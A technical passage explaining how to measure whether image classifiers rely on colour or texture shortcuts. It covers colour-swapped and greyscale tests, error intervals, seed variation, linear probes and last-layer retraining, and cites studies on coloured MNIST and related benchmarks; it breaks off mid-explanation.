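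A greyscale-trained reference gives the ceiling for greyscale images but is less suitable for colour-swapped ones, because its training included no colour. A better reference for swapped images is a network trained on coloured images in which colour is unrelated to class. Eulig and colleagues trained one for each property they tested. After this training, ResNet18, a standard network, recognised shape at least 99% of the time but texture only 62% of the time. A score of 60% would therefore be close to the ceiling for texture but far below it for shape.

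Any reference model should have the same design, number of training images and training time as the model under test. Its score is still an estimate, and a well-trained model can beat it by a point or two.

### Shape-follow and colour-follow rates

On colour-swapped images, the shape-follow rate is the percentage of answers that match the shape's class, which equals accuracy when the labels have no noise. The colour-follow rate is the percentage that match the colour's class, and "neither" is the percentage that match neither class. With only two classes, every answer matches one or the other, so "neither" is always 0 and a random guess counts as following shape or colour.

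Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, report both rates for a shortcut based on texture. They drew ten kinds of digit with patterned strokes and varied how often the pattern matched the digit. They then fitted simple classifiers to ten fixed sets of image features, most of them taken from neural networks. These are the averages, with "neither" calculated from the other two rates:

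| Pattern matches digit in training | Matched accuracy | Shape-follow | Texture-follow | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no link) | 61.7% | 58.9% | 5.1% | 36.0% |
| 75% | 91.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 30.4% |
| 100% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 97.5% | 2.0% |

The classifiers in the first row gave the texture's class 5.1% of the time, although they had no reason to use the texture. Ordinary mistakes can produce that figure, because the classifiers were wrong on 41.1% of the images, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, each digit would get about 4.6% of the images. A colour-follow rate is evidence of a colour shortcut only if it is clearly higher than (1 − shape-follow rate)/(K − 1). In the second row that baseline is 6.9%, but the actual rate is 31.3%.

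Errors are rarely spread quite evenly, of course, which is another reason to rotate through all the possible colour swaps.

The two rates should never add up to more than 100%. If they do, some images have kept the colour of their own class and count towards both. *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis (Hidayat, 2026), tested networks on digits with photographic backgrounds, with eight backgrounds tied to each digit in training. After the backgrounds were shuffled, eight networks voting together got 88.4% of the digits right and gave the class tied to the background on 16.3% of images. These rates add up to 104.7%, so at least 4.7% of the images must have had a background from their own class. A random shuffle of ten classes leaves one in place on average, which would be enough to explain the overlap.

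### Off-diagonal testing and the shape-bias fraction

Other researchers measure the same behaviour under different names and with different zero points. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) arranges the combinations of shape and colour in a grid, with shapes along one side and colours along the other. Each shape has only one colour in training, so all the training images lie on the diagonal. The other cells hold the combinations in which shape and colour conflict.

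In one experiment, three kinds of network were trained to sort simple shapes, such as squares and triangles, into three classes. Shape, size, orientation and colour each predicted the class perfectly. The networks relied on colour far more than on the other features, with accuracy close to 100% when the correct answer was the class that matched the colour. When the correct answer was the class that matched the shape, two of the three kinds of network scored 33.3%.

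That 33.3% looks like guessing, but it is the score of a pure colour rule. Scimeca and colleagues average over all the cells, including the diagonal, where colour gives the right shape. Their measure is the same as accuracy on random colours. If A is this average over L classes and D is the accuracy on the diagonal, the shape-follow rate on the off-diagonal cells is:

(L × A − D)/(L − 1)

With A = 33.3%, D = 100% and L = 3, the shape-follow rate is 0. If the average A were 50%, the rate would be only 25%.

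Eulig and colleagues also used three classes, but tested only the off-diagonal cells. When each digit had its own hue in training, ResNet18's shape accuracy was 0.00. When 5% of the training images broke that link, it rose to 0.98. The 0.00 reflects the same behaviour as Scimeca and colleagues' 33.3%, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which cells were tested.

The shape-bias fraction, which Geirhos and colleagues used for objects with the outline of one class and the texture of another, has a different drawback: it leaves out answers that match neither. The fraction is n<sub>s</sub>/(n<sub>s</sub> + n<sub>t</sub>), where n<sub>s</sub> is the number of answers that match the shape and n<sub>t</sub> the number that match the texture. It was 22.1% for the network ResNet-50 and 95.9% for people. Burgert and colleagues suspect the human figure is somewhat too high, because people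 answered by clicking on icons of the objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

The fraction leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same fraction as one with 80% and 20%. Both get 80%, although the first model rarely recognises either cue.

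This is a practical problem with the original images. Kim and colleagues tested those images on convolutional networks, the most common kind of image network at the time of the original experiment, and allowed all the labels the networks had learned. On average, only 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture, while 75% matched neither. Restricting the networks to a preselected set of labels raised the rates to 20% for shape and 30% for texture. Based on these averages, the shape-bias fraction would rise from 16% to 40% with the same networks and images.

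I would report the shape-follow and colour-follow rates themselves, because readers can calculate the fraction from them but can't recover the rates from the fraction.

### Reading four invented models

The following models are hypothetical. Each was trained on data with ten equally common classes and a perfect link between colour and class, and a suitable reference network scores about 98% on every test set.

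| Invented model | Matched | Greyscale | Colour-swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| B | 99% | 91% | 12% |
| C | 99% | 10% | 0% |
| D | 99% | 35% | 95% |

Model A relies on shape. Removing the colour lowers its score by one point and changing the colour lowers it by two, so colour has hardly any effect on its answers, though the model may still represent colour internally.

Model B can recognise most shapes without colour, but gets only 12% right when the colour is wrong. Colour is probably overriding shape, for reasons a later section discusses. We can check this with the colour-follow rate. If it is 86%, colour decides nearly all the answers. If it is 10%, the wrong answers are scattered over many classes and something else about the recoloured images is causing the errors, so the recolouring is the first thing to inspect.

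Model C's scores fit the predictions for a colour-only rule. The 0% on colour-swapped images is stronger evidence than the 10% on greyscale images, since guessing would have scored about 10% on both sets. A model that has not learned shape would get that greyscale score, but there are other possible explanations for it, which the next section covers.

Model D fits none of the predicted patterns. It can't have got 95% of the swapped images right by using colour, so it must recognise the shapes. Its greyscale score of 35% therefore points to a problem with the grey images. Perhaps the objects differ from their background in colour but hardly in brightness, or the conversion put values into a channel that was always empty in training. A high score on a swapped set shows that a model can use shape and prefers it to colour, even if its greyscale score is poor.

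Real results are usually less tidy. In another experiment, Park and colleagues laid patterns over small photographs from ten classes and again fitted classifiers to fixed image features. With a perfect link between pattern and class, the classifiers averaged 100% accuracy on matched images, 35.6% with the pattern removed and 11.4% with a conflicting pattern. The classifiers were following the pattern on the conflicting images, since 85.5% of their answers were the pattern's class, even though 11.4% accuracy is close to the 10% expected from guessing.

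The 35.6% should also be compared with the 65.9% that classifiers trained with no link between pattern and class scored on the images without patterns. Chance is 10%, so the shortcut-trained classifiers got a little under half of the way from chance to this reference. Their capability was partial, but much better than a comparison with 100% would suggest. These figures are averages over seven sets of features, so a mixture of very good and very poor classifiers could produce the same result.

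### Sampling error

Every score depends on which images happened to be in the test set. For an accuracy p measured on n separate images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. At 10% accuracy, the interval is ±0.6 points for 10,000 images, the size that *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives for the Colored MNIST test set, and ±2.6 points for 500 images. Chance on ten classes is 10%, so a score of 12% is clearly above chance with 10,000 images but not with 500.

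This formula assumes that the possible scores follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small test sets. Papers on testing language models, where the same statistics apply, disagree about how large a test set needs to be. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) accepts the approximation above about 100 questions, while *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it below a few hundred.

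The formula breaks down completely at 0%, a score that matters a great deal here. If a model gets none of 500 swapped images right, the formula gives an interval of ±0, as if the true rate were certain. The Wilson interval, which *CogniLoad* (2025) uses for its error bars, avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√((p(1 − p) + z²/4n)/n)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 0 out of 500, the interval runs from 0 to 0.8%. With 0 out of 50, it runs from 0 to 7.1%, which is still below the 10% expected from guessing, but not by much.

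The difference between two test-set scores should have its own interval. When both sets contain versions of the same images, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the error from the differences between paired scores. Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 greyscale images right and 380 of the colour-swapped versions. If it gets 30 images right only in greyscale and 10 only when swapped, the difference is 4 points, ±2.5. Treating the two sets as unrelated would give ±5.1, and the difference would look like noise.

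### Several training seeds

These intervals describe one trained network. Retraining with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights or the order of the images, can produce a network that behaves differently.

The effect is usually small on matched images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found pairs of seeds whose accuracy differed by more than one point on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With full training, most of that difference was what one would expect if each network made independent errors on the particular test images.

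Seeds can differ much more on images that break a shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that changing only the seed greatly changed how far language models relied on shortcuts. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same. In two of the set-ups, most of the five seeds did well on three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two did much worse on all three. These networks started from identical weights, so only the order of the training images could have caused the difference.

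An average would hide a split between networks. Ten networks with a mean shape-follow rate of 50% might all be near 50%, or five might be near 95% and five near 5%. The first result would suggest that each network uses both shape and colour, while the second would suggest that each learns to rely mainly on one of them. Plotting each network's rate as a separate point shows which pattern is present.

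The split between runs doesn't always occur. Scimeca and colleagues trained each kind of network ten times and found little variation in which cues it preferred. But a few runs can't rule out a split. If each run has a one-in-five chance of going wrong, the chance of seeing no bad run is 51% with three runs, 33% with five and 11% with ten.

Results also depend partly on luck in how colours are assigned to classes, because some pairs of colours are easier to tell apart than others. Hidayat dealt with the corresponding problem for backgrounds by generating five datasets and training four times on each. The estimated improvement from using eight networks instead of one was 17.1 points, but even with those 20 runs, the 95% interval ran from 8.4 to 26.8.

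## What a near-chance greyscale score shows

A researcher can conclude more from a high greyscale score than from a low one. If a model labels 91% of grey digits correctly, and the classes can't be told apart by brightness, it can distinguish the digits without colour. If it scores 10% on ten classes, which is chance level, it failed on these images, but the reason may have little to do with whether it learned shape.

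In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on ordinary MNIST digits, which are white on black. It scored 99.5% on new white-on-black digits but only 28.3% on negatives, which have dark strokes on a light background. Without batch normalisation, the score on negatives was 12.2%, close to chance. The images had no colour, so the network must have recognised the ordinary digits by the pattern of their strokes, but what it had learned didn't carry over to the negatives.

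### Five explanations and how to separate them

A near-chance greyscale score has at least five possible explanations:

1. The model learned nothing useful about shape.
2. The model represents shape in its inner layers, but its output layer doesn't use that information.
3. The model treats grey as one more colour, which pushes every image towards the same class.
4. Grey images are so unlike the training images that the model's processing breaks down.
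5. The test set is faulty, perhaps because the digits are too faint or the software normalised them wrongly.

These can also occur together. A model that learned nothing about shape may treat grey as a kind of red as well.

The table shows what to expect if only one explanation applies. "Scores" are the output layer's values for each class, and "red images" stands for any set of images that shows all the digits in one training colour. Any two rows differ in at least one column, which can be used to tell those two explanations apart.

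| Explanation | Do the scores reflect shape among red images? | Do they among grey images? | Can a probe find shape in the inner layers? | Does a model trained on random colours do well on the same grey images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shape learned | no | no | no | yes |
| Output layer ignores shape | no | no | yes | yes |
| Grey acts as a colour | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Processing breaks down | yes | no | yes, on coloured images | yes |
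| Faulty test set | either | no | either | no |

The next section covers probes. The other checks need only the model's outputs and, for the last column, a second model.

### Grey as an unfamiliar input

After an image is converted to greyscale, the network still receives a number in every colour channel, and it may respond to those numbers as if they were evidence of colour.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem in photographs with parts missing. They blacked out patches of ImageNet pictures and recorded how the predictions of the network ResNet-50 changed. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once the black patches covered a quarter of the picture, most of the changed predictions had little to do with its contents. Filling the patches with the dataset's average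 colour or with random colours gave much the same result.

Jain and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using vision transformers, which split an image into patches and can skip some of them. Colour has no equivalent remedy, because an ordinary image network can't skip a pixel's colour and still process its brightness.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) make a similar point in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise, such as a car or a truck. In training, the digit was correlated with the vehicle. To test whether a network had learned the vehicles, they replaced the digit with a black area. They warn that the network could still base its answer on that area, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so an empty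 area looks more like a 1. Such a network would label every image with the vehicle associated with 1s and score 50%, whatever it had learned about vehicles.

A network that outputs "3" whenever the red channel is bright enough would classify every bright grey digit as a 3, because bright grey pixels have high red values too.

A model can also use the absence of colour as a shortcut. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) altered CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so that 95% of the training images were grey in five classes and 5% were grey in the other five. A network trained on this mixture scored 89.0% on coloured test images and predicted the mostly coloured classes too often. A network trained only on grey images scored 93.0% on the same coloured test images. In another experiment, they trained a network only on colour images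 and then fitted a linear classifier to its internal features. The classifier separated grey images from coloured ones with 82% accuracy, so the network's features differed between the two even though its training had not required it to distinguish them.

A network's processing can also break down without pushing its answer towards the class associated with a particular colour. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) rotated digits and added noise to photographs in increasing amounts. As the images became less familiar, the signals in the later layers became weaker, and the output depended more on the biases, constants that a network adds at each layer whatever the input. The predictions moved towards the best guess without seeing the image, which for ten equally common classes is a probability of 10% for each. They found the same pattern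 on eight datasets, though not for every kind of unfamiliar input.

Whether greyscale counts as unfamiliar depends on the training images. It seems to cause few problems for networks trained on varied photographs:

- Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, found that three such networks lost an average of 4.81 percentage points on grey pictures.
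- *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) reports that a face-recognition network trained in colour was about equally accurate on grey and coloured faces.
- *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) describes a check on 88 networks, using grey images with contrast reduced to 20%. Twelve networks scored below 50%, and the other 76 did almost as well as on the colour originals.

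These results don't apply to coloured digits. Photographs contain plenty of greyish pixels, and the colours in the face pictures varied between photographs of the same person. A network trained on pure red and pure green digits had no training pixels with both the red and green channels lit, as grey pixels do. It may do as badly on grey as the green-only network of Elavarthi and colleagues did on red and blue.

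### The histogram of answers

The easiest check is to count how often the model gave each answer. The MNIST test set has slightly unequal classes, so a model that always answers "1" scores 11.35% and one that always answers "5" scores 8.92%. With 10,000 images, both scores are far enough from 10% to look like more than sampling error, so the first could be mistaken for a slight ability to recognise shape and the second for a slight tendency to get it wrong.

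Entropy summarises the histogram in one number:

H = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log₂ p<sub>k</sub>

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers that are class k. H is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer, and 3.32 bits if it gives ten answers equally often. When Geirhos and colleagues used this measure with 16 classes, the networks spread their answers evenly across the classes for grey photographs. For very noisy photographs, two of the three networks answered "bottle" almost every time, so their entropy fell close to 0.

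If a model puts most grey digits in one class, it may be treating grey as a colour, or its processing may have broken down. Changing the brightness of the digits can help show which. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy found that individual channels inside their network responded to particular ranges of grey level. If a model classifies nearly all dim grey digits as "3" and nearly all bright ones as "8", it is probably using the grey level as a cue.

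A model's answers can depend on shape even when their histogram is even. For example, a model could label every 1 correctly and mix up the other nine digits in a regular way, calling every 3 an 8, every 8 a 5, and so on. It would score 11.35%, although its answers would depend entirely on shape. A table of answers by true class would show this pattern. With two equally common classes, such as 3s and 8s, a score of exactly 50% rules out such a pattern, because the model must then answer "3" equally often for both.

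The model's answer probabilities are weaker evidence. Nearly equal probabilities for all classes would fit the kind of breakdown that Kang and colleagues describe, but high confidence does not rule it out. On the mixture of red, green and blue digits, the green-only network of Elavarthi and colleagues gave its wrong answers an average probability of 93% to 96%, depending on the digit.

The "bottle" answers do not necessarily contradict Kang and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Geirhos and colleagues found that the favoured classes did not match the class frequencies in training, but they counted only the top answer. The same class can come top every time even when all the probabilities are nearly equal.

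### Other colours and positive controls

Testing the model on digits in unseen colours, such as blue and yellow, shows whether the problem is specific to grey. If the model does well on them, it can use shape, and something about the grey images must have caused the failure. If it also scores near chance on every new colour, it may have learned no shape, or it may just handle unfamiliar colours badly.

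Test images recoloured at random with the training colours avoid the second possibility. A red 8 has a familiar colour and a familiar shape, and only the combination is new. A model that relies on colour and a model that guesses would get about the same overall score on these images, so the researcher has to examine the results for each colour separately, as described below.

A positive control is a test that should succeed if the equipment works. Here, the researcher can take a reference network trained on digits in random colours and test it on the same grey files with the same code. If the network does well, the files contain legible digits and the code can process them. If it scores near chance, the first model's greyscale score is not evidence about what that model learned.

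A control network trained on many colours is best for checking the greyscale images. A control trained only on red and green digits, with colour unrelated to class, has seen as little grey as the model under test. If the many-colour control succeeds and the red-and-green one fails, unfamiliarity with grey is enough to cause a near-chance score.

Any control that includes grey training images should include them equally often in every class. Hosseini and colleagues trained networks on all ten digits plus negatives of nine of them, then tested the networks on negatives of the tenth. The score was 97.7% with batch normalisation and 0% without. Because 0% is well below chance, it suggests that the network without batch normalisation had learned that negatives never belonged to the tenth digit.

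The argument for retraining comes from research on methods for identifying the most important pixels in an image. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that when accuracy falls after pixels are removed, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar look of the altered image. It proposes retraining the network on altered images. When Jain and colleagues did this with half the patches blacked out, ResNet-50 changed its answers much less often.

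They also warn that a retrained network is a different model, so findings about it may not apply to the original. A successful control therefore shows that the grey images are legible, but not that the original model processes grey normally. It can also miss a fault that affects only the original model, such as a channel that was always empty during that model's training.

### Holding colour fixed

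The most informative check compares images of the same colour. A model may label every red digit a 3, but with more confidence for red 3s than for red 8s. In that case, shape affects the scores, but not enough to change the predicted digit.

Subtracting the average effect of each colour can reveal this:

1. Make a copy of every held-out digit in each training colour and in grey, so that every colour has the same mix of shapes.
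2. Use half of the digits to calculate m<sub>k</sub>(c), the average score for class k among images of colour c.
3. For each image in the other half, subtract m<sub>k</sub>(c) from its score for class k.
4. Take the class with the highest corrected score as the new answer.

This works perfectly if shape and colour make separate contributions to the score:

score for class k = a<sub>k</sub>(shape) + b<sub>k</sub>(colour)

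The average for a colour then contains all of b<sub>k</sub>(colour), and subtracting it leaves only differences due to shape. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network trained on photographs of birds gave a bird on a background roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Coloured digits may fit the formula less well, because their colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

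Here is an invented model trained on red 3s and green 8s. Each number is its score for "3" minus its score for "8", so it answers "3" when the number is positive.

| Colour | Typical 3 | Typical 8 | Average for the colour | 3 after subtraction | 8 after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Green | −4 | −6 | −5 | 1 | −1 |
| Grey | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

Differences in handwriting would scatter real images around these values. If the scatter follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the model scores almost 100% on matched images, almost 0% on colour-swapped ones and 51% on grey ones. A model that uses only colour would have nearly the same scores. But after the subtraction, the model here gets 84% right in every colour, including grey. A model with no information about shape would have the same values for 3s and 8s in each row, so it would score at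 chance after the subtraction.

The corrected score needs checking in each colour separately, because differences in the amount of ink can make a colour-only model appear to recognise shape. Suppose a model adds up the red in an image, subtracts the green, and answers 3 if the result is positive and 8 if it is negative. An 8 usually has more ink than a 3, so a typical red 8 might get 5.5 and a typical red 3 only 4.5. Subtracting the red average of 5 leaves 0.5 for the 8 and −0.5 for the 3, so both answers are wrong. In green, the 8 gets −5.5 and the 3 gets −4.5. Subtracting the green average of −5 leaves −0.5 for the 8 and 0.5 for the 3, so both answers are right. A model that recognises shape should beat chance in both colours.

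The subtraction uses no labels, so it can't have learned to recognise the digits itself, and a high corrected score is good evidence that shape affects the model's outputs. A low corrected score is weaker evidence that the model hasn't learned shape, because colour may strengthen or suppress the effect of shape instead of adding to it, or the inner layers may hold shape information that never reaches the output.

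### What each combination of results supports

Suppose a model scores near chance on greyscale images and below chance on colour-swapped ones. If most of its wrong answers on the swapped images are the class normally associated with the colour, it is fair to conclude that the model follows colour. Concluding that it has not learned shape needs more evidence, because the invented model above gets the same two scores as a model that has learned nothing about shape.

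The table assumes a high score on the matched test set and no brightness leak.

| Greyscale | Colour-swapped | Other checks | What one may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Any score | None needed | The model can classify by shape without colour. |
| Near chance | High | None needed | The model can use shape, and something about the grey images caused the failure. |
| Near chance | Near chance | Positive control does well | The model used neither cue reliably on the altered images. Whether it can recognise shape remains open. |
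| Near chance | Below chance, mostly the colour's class | None yet | The model follows colour when the cues conflict. It did not classify these grey images by shape, but it may still have learned shape. |
| Near chance | Below chance, mostly the colour's class | Corrected scores beat chance in every colour | Shape affects the model's output scores, but colour outweighs it. |
| Near chance | Below chance, mostly the colour's class | Corrected scores near chance in every colour, and positive control does well | There is no sign that shape affects the output, even in familiar colours. The inner layers may still represent it. |
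| Near chance | Any score | Positive control is also near chance | The greyscale result supports no claim about what the model learned. |

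## Checking whether shape is represented inside the model

A model's inner layers may represent shape even when shape has no visible effect on the model's output. To check, a researcher has to examine the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces from an image. The final layer turns the activations from the layer before it into a score for each class.

### Fitting a probe

A probe is a simple classifier fitted to these activations. For coloured digits, the steps are:

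1. Freeze the trained model so that its weights can't change, and run it in evaluation mode.
2. Take digits the model hasn't seen and colour them with the training colours, using each colour equally often in every class.
3. Run these images through the model and save the activations at one layer.
4. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the class from the activations, using some of the images.
5. Test the classifier on the rest.

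The usual choice for step 4 is multinomial logistic regression, which gives class k the probability

p<sub>k</sub> = exp(w<sub>k</sub> · h + b<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(w<sub>j</sub> · h + b<sub>j</sub>)

Here h is the list of activations, and w<sub>k</sub> and b<sub>k</sub> are the weights and the constant fitted for class k. The probe can only compare weighted sums, so it succeeds only if the layer already holds shape in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. This restriction is deliberate, because a powerful enough classifier could work out a digit's shape from the pixels alone.

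Colour has to be independent of class in the probe's images. If all the 3s were red and all the 8s green, the probe could score 100% from colour alone. Using the training colours for these images is safer than using grey, which may disrupt the model's processing. If the set contains several coloured copies of one handwritten digit, they should all go in the probe's training set or all in its test set. Otherwise the probe could do well on the test images by recognising digits it has already seen in another colour.

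### Last-layer retraining

A probe that reads the last hidden layer and predicts the model's own classes has the same form as the model's final layer, so the researcher can replace that layer with the probe. This is last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, and it produces a working classifier that should depend less on colour. A probe that reads an earlier layer or predicts another property, such as the digit's colour, serves only as a measurement.

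On their main benchmarks, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new layer with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. They did this ten times, each time on a different random subset with equal numbers of images from every combination of class and shortcut, and averaged the weights.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) examined why retraining the last layer helps. They trained small networks on strings of binary values in which an easy rule usually gave the right label and a harder rule always did. The hidden units split into two groups, one for each rule. Retraining worked mainly by reducing the weights on the easy rule's units. Those units remained, so a model repaired this way probably still represents colour but relies on it less.

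Retraining only the last layer can't add information that the earlier layers don't provide. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained its last layer on versions of those photographs with the original textures removed. On images whose outline and texture conflicted, its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on the altered photographs reached 81.4%.

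Still, the last layer accounts for much of the difference between training methods. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared standard training with methods designed to resist shortcuts, including one that minimises the error on the worst-performing group instead of the average error. Across four image datasets and two text datasets, the special methods usually did much better at first, but after last-layer retraining their advantage was never more than one or two percentage points. Standard training had produced almost equally useful features but weighted them badly.

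### Coloured digits before and after retraining

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried last-layer retraining on a version of coloured MNIST they call ColorMNIST. It has five colours and five classes, each made up of two digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). Each class is assigned its own colour, which appears in a chosen share of its training images. The rest have one of the other four colours. The images for retraining and testing have random colours.

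The table shows the worst-group accuracy of a small convolutional network, averaged over three training runs at each setting. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of class and colour where the model does worst.

| Colour matches class in training | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 94.5% | not reported |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
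| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

In the bottom two rows, the original network got every image wrong in at least one combination of class and colour. Replacing only its last layer raised the worst-group accuracy to about 80%, compared with about 20% for guessing. Shape was therefore easy to read from the last hidden layer, even though the original network's answers showed little sign of it.

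The typical accuracy after retraining was probably higher than these figures suggest. If the test set was the usual 10,000 MNIST images, each of the 25 combinations of class and colour has about 400. Even if the true accuracy were 80% for every combination, the lowest of the 25 scores would be about 76% by chance.

But the 77.3% doesn't show that the network learned shape during training. Kirichenko and colleagues report no scores for an untrained network or for raw pixels on this dataset. Logistic regression on the original MNIST pixels can tell the ten digits apart with roughly 90% accuracy. Grouping the digits in pairs makes the task harder for a linear classifier, which must give a 0 and a 1 the same label, but some of the 77.3% may have been achievable before training.

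The differences between the rows are more informative, because only the colouring of the training images changed. Accuracy after retraining was 16.5 points higher when colour matched the class on 80% of the images than when it always matched. Either the mismatched images taught the network more about shape, or the perfect link with colour made shape harder to read from the network than before training. A comparison with an untrained network would help to separate these explanations.

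### Two-part images and a test for borrowed features

Kirichenko and colleagues included a useful control in their experiments with the two-part images described earlier, which they call "Dominoes". The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the shortcut. The bottom half defines the class and comes from one of three pairs: handwritten 7s and 9s, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks. The digit in the top half corresponded to the class in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

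When the top and bottom halves of the training images always matched, the networks scored 0% on the worst combination of the two. To test what the networks had learned, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to the activations of the last convolutional layer, using images in which the two halves were unrelated. Blanking the top half would not have been a clean test, for the reason given in the previous section. When the halves matched in 95% or 99% of training images, the classifier did almost as well as a network trained only on the bottom halves. Even when they always matched, it scored highly on the 7s and 9s and on the clothes.

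For the control, they trained a network on the top halves alone, so it never saw the pictures that defined the class. They then refitted its last layer to classify the bottom halves:

| Bottom half | Accuracy with features learned from the top half alone |
|---|---|
| 7s and 9s | 92.5% |
| Coats and dresses | 92.1% |
| Cars and trucks | 61.4% |

A probe using features from a network trained only to tell 0s from 1s separated coats from dresses 92.1% of the time. Features that detect edges and strokes are useful for many kinds of picture, so a high probe score doesn't show that the network learned the distinction being probed.

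With 95% or 99% matching, networks trained on both halves beat the control on all three datasets, which is good evidence that they had learned something about the bottom half. With 100% matching, only the network trained on 7s and 9s clearly beat the control, scoring 99% against 92%. The clothes were also easy to classify from the activations of the network trained on them, but no easier than from features learned from 0s and 1s. For the cars and trucks, the control and the network trained on both halves had similar scores, neither far above the 50% expected from guessing.

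### When training makes shape harder to read

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) compared trained and untrained networks and found that training sometimes reduced a network's information about shape. Their images combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They probed AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard image networks, with linear classifiers fitted to images in which shape, texture and colour were unrelated.

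Even before training, probes could identify shape, colour and texture well above chance. Colour was the easiest and texture the hardest. A probe on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights identified colour perfectly.

The researchers then trained networks on images in which shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, as with the red 3s and green 8s. Probes could identify colour almost perfectly from AlexNet, but shape much less accurately. In two of the upper layers, the probe identified shape less accurately than in the untrained network. The same was true of ResNet-50 in the layer just before its output. Poorly tuned probes are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers tried 36 combinations of settings for each probe and kept the best.

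This also happened without a perfect link. In another experiment, colour defined the class and shape agreed with it only some of the time, so shape still carried some information about the label. Shape was generally no more readable than before training, and often less so. The exception was at 90% agreement, where shape became slightly more readable, so the loss doesn't simply grow with the strength of the link.

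Hermann and Lampinen also tested networks on strings of 32 binary values instead of pictures. The first half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and the second half contained a harder one, which depended on whether two of the values differed. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it predicted the label only 80% of the time and the harder one predicted it 90% of the time.

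Probes could read the harder feature reliably only from networks that were using it. From the other networks, they could recover one of the feature's individual input values with about 80% accuracy, so those networks had kept input information but had not combined it in a usable way. *What shapes feature representations?* also reports that more flexible, nonlinear probes trained on 2,048 examples did only slightly better. For digits, the equivalent would be a layer that represents individual strokes but not which digit they form.

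### Networks that ignore the harder feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested outputs rather than inner layers. They trained models on two-part images of digits and vehicles in which both halves always predicted the label. After training, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image.

In all four kinds of network tested, replacing the vehicles left the output scores almost unchanged, while replacing the digits made the scores useless for predicting the label. One of the networks classified the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on them alone, so they were not too difficult to learn.

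This result is stronger than finding that a model's answers follow the shortcut. If shape had affected the scores but colour had outweighed it, as in the invented model of the previous section, replacing the shape would have changed the scores, though not necessarily the answers. Shah and colleagues found almost no change in the scores either, so their networks were not using the vehicles. An output test can't show whether an inner layer represented them.

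Their mathematical result does concern the inside of a network, one with a single hidden layer and d inputs. Two of the inputs predicted the label perfectly. One needed only a single threshold to separate the classes, while the other had alternating bands of values for the two classes. After training, the weights on the simple input were larger than those on the banded input by a factor of roughly √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The weights on the banded input had barely moved from their random starting values. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a two-layer convolutional network, which quickly learns the shortcut but barely learns the harder feature.

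### How the findings fit together

Kirichenko and colleagues first present their finding that networks learn the harder feature as contrary to the findings of Hermann and Lampinen and of Shah and colleagues. Later in the paper, they say their results add to Hermann and Lampinen's and do not contradict Shah's. The later description is more accurate, because differences between the experiments explain most of the disagreement.

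The biggest difference is whether the training set contains exceptions to the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues calculate how much these matter for two classes. Suppose colour matches the class on a share λ of the images, and part of the network already predicts the class from colour as well as possible. It will give the colour's class a probability of λ:

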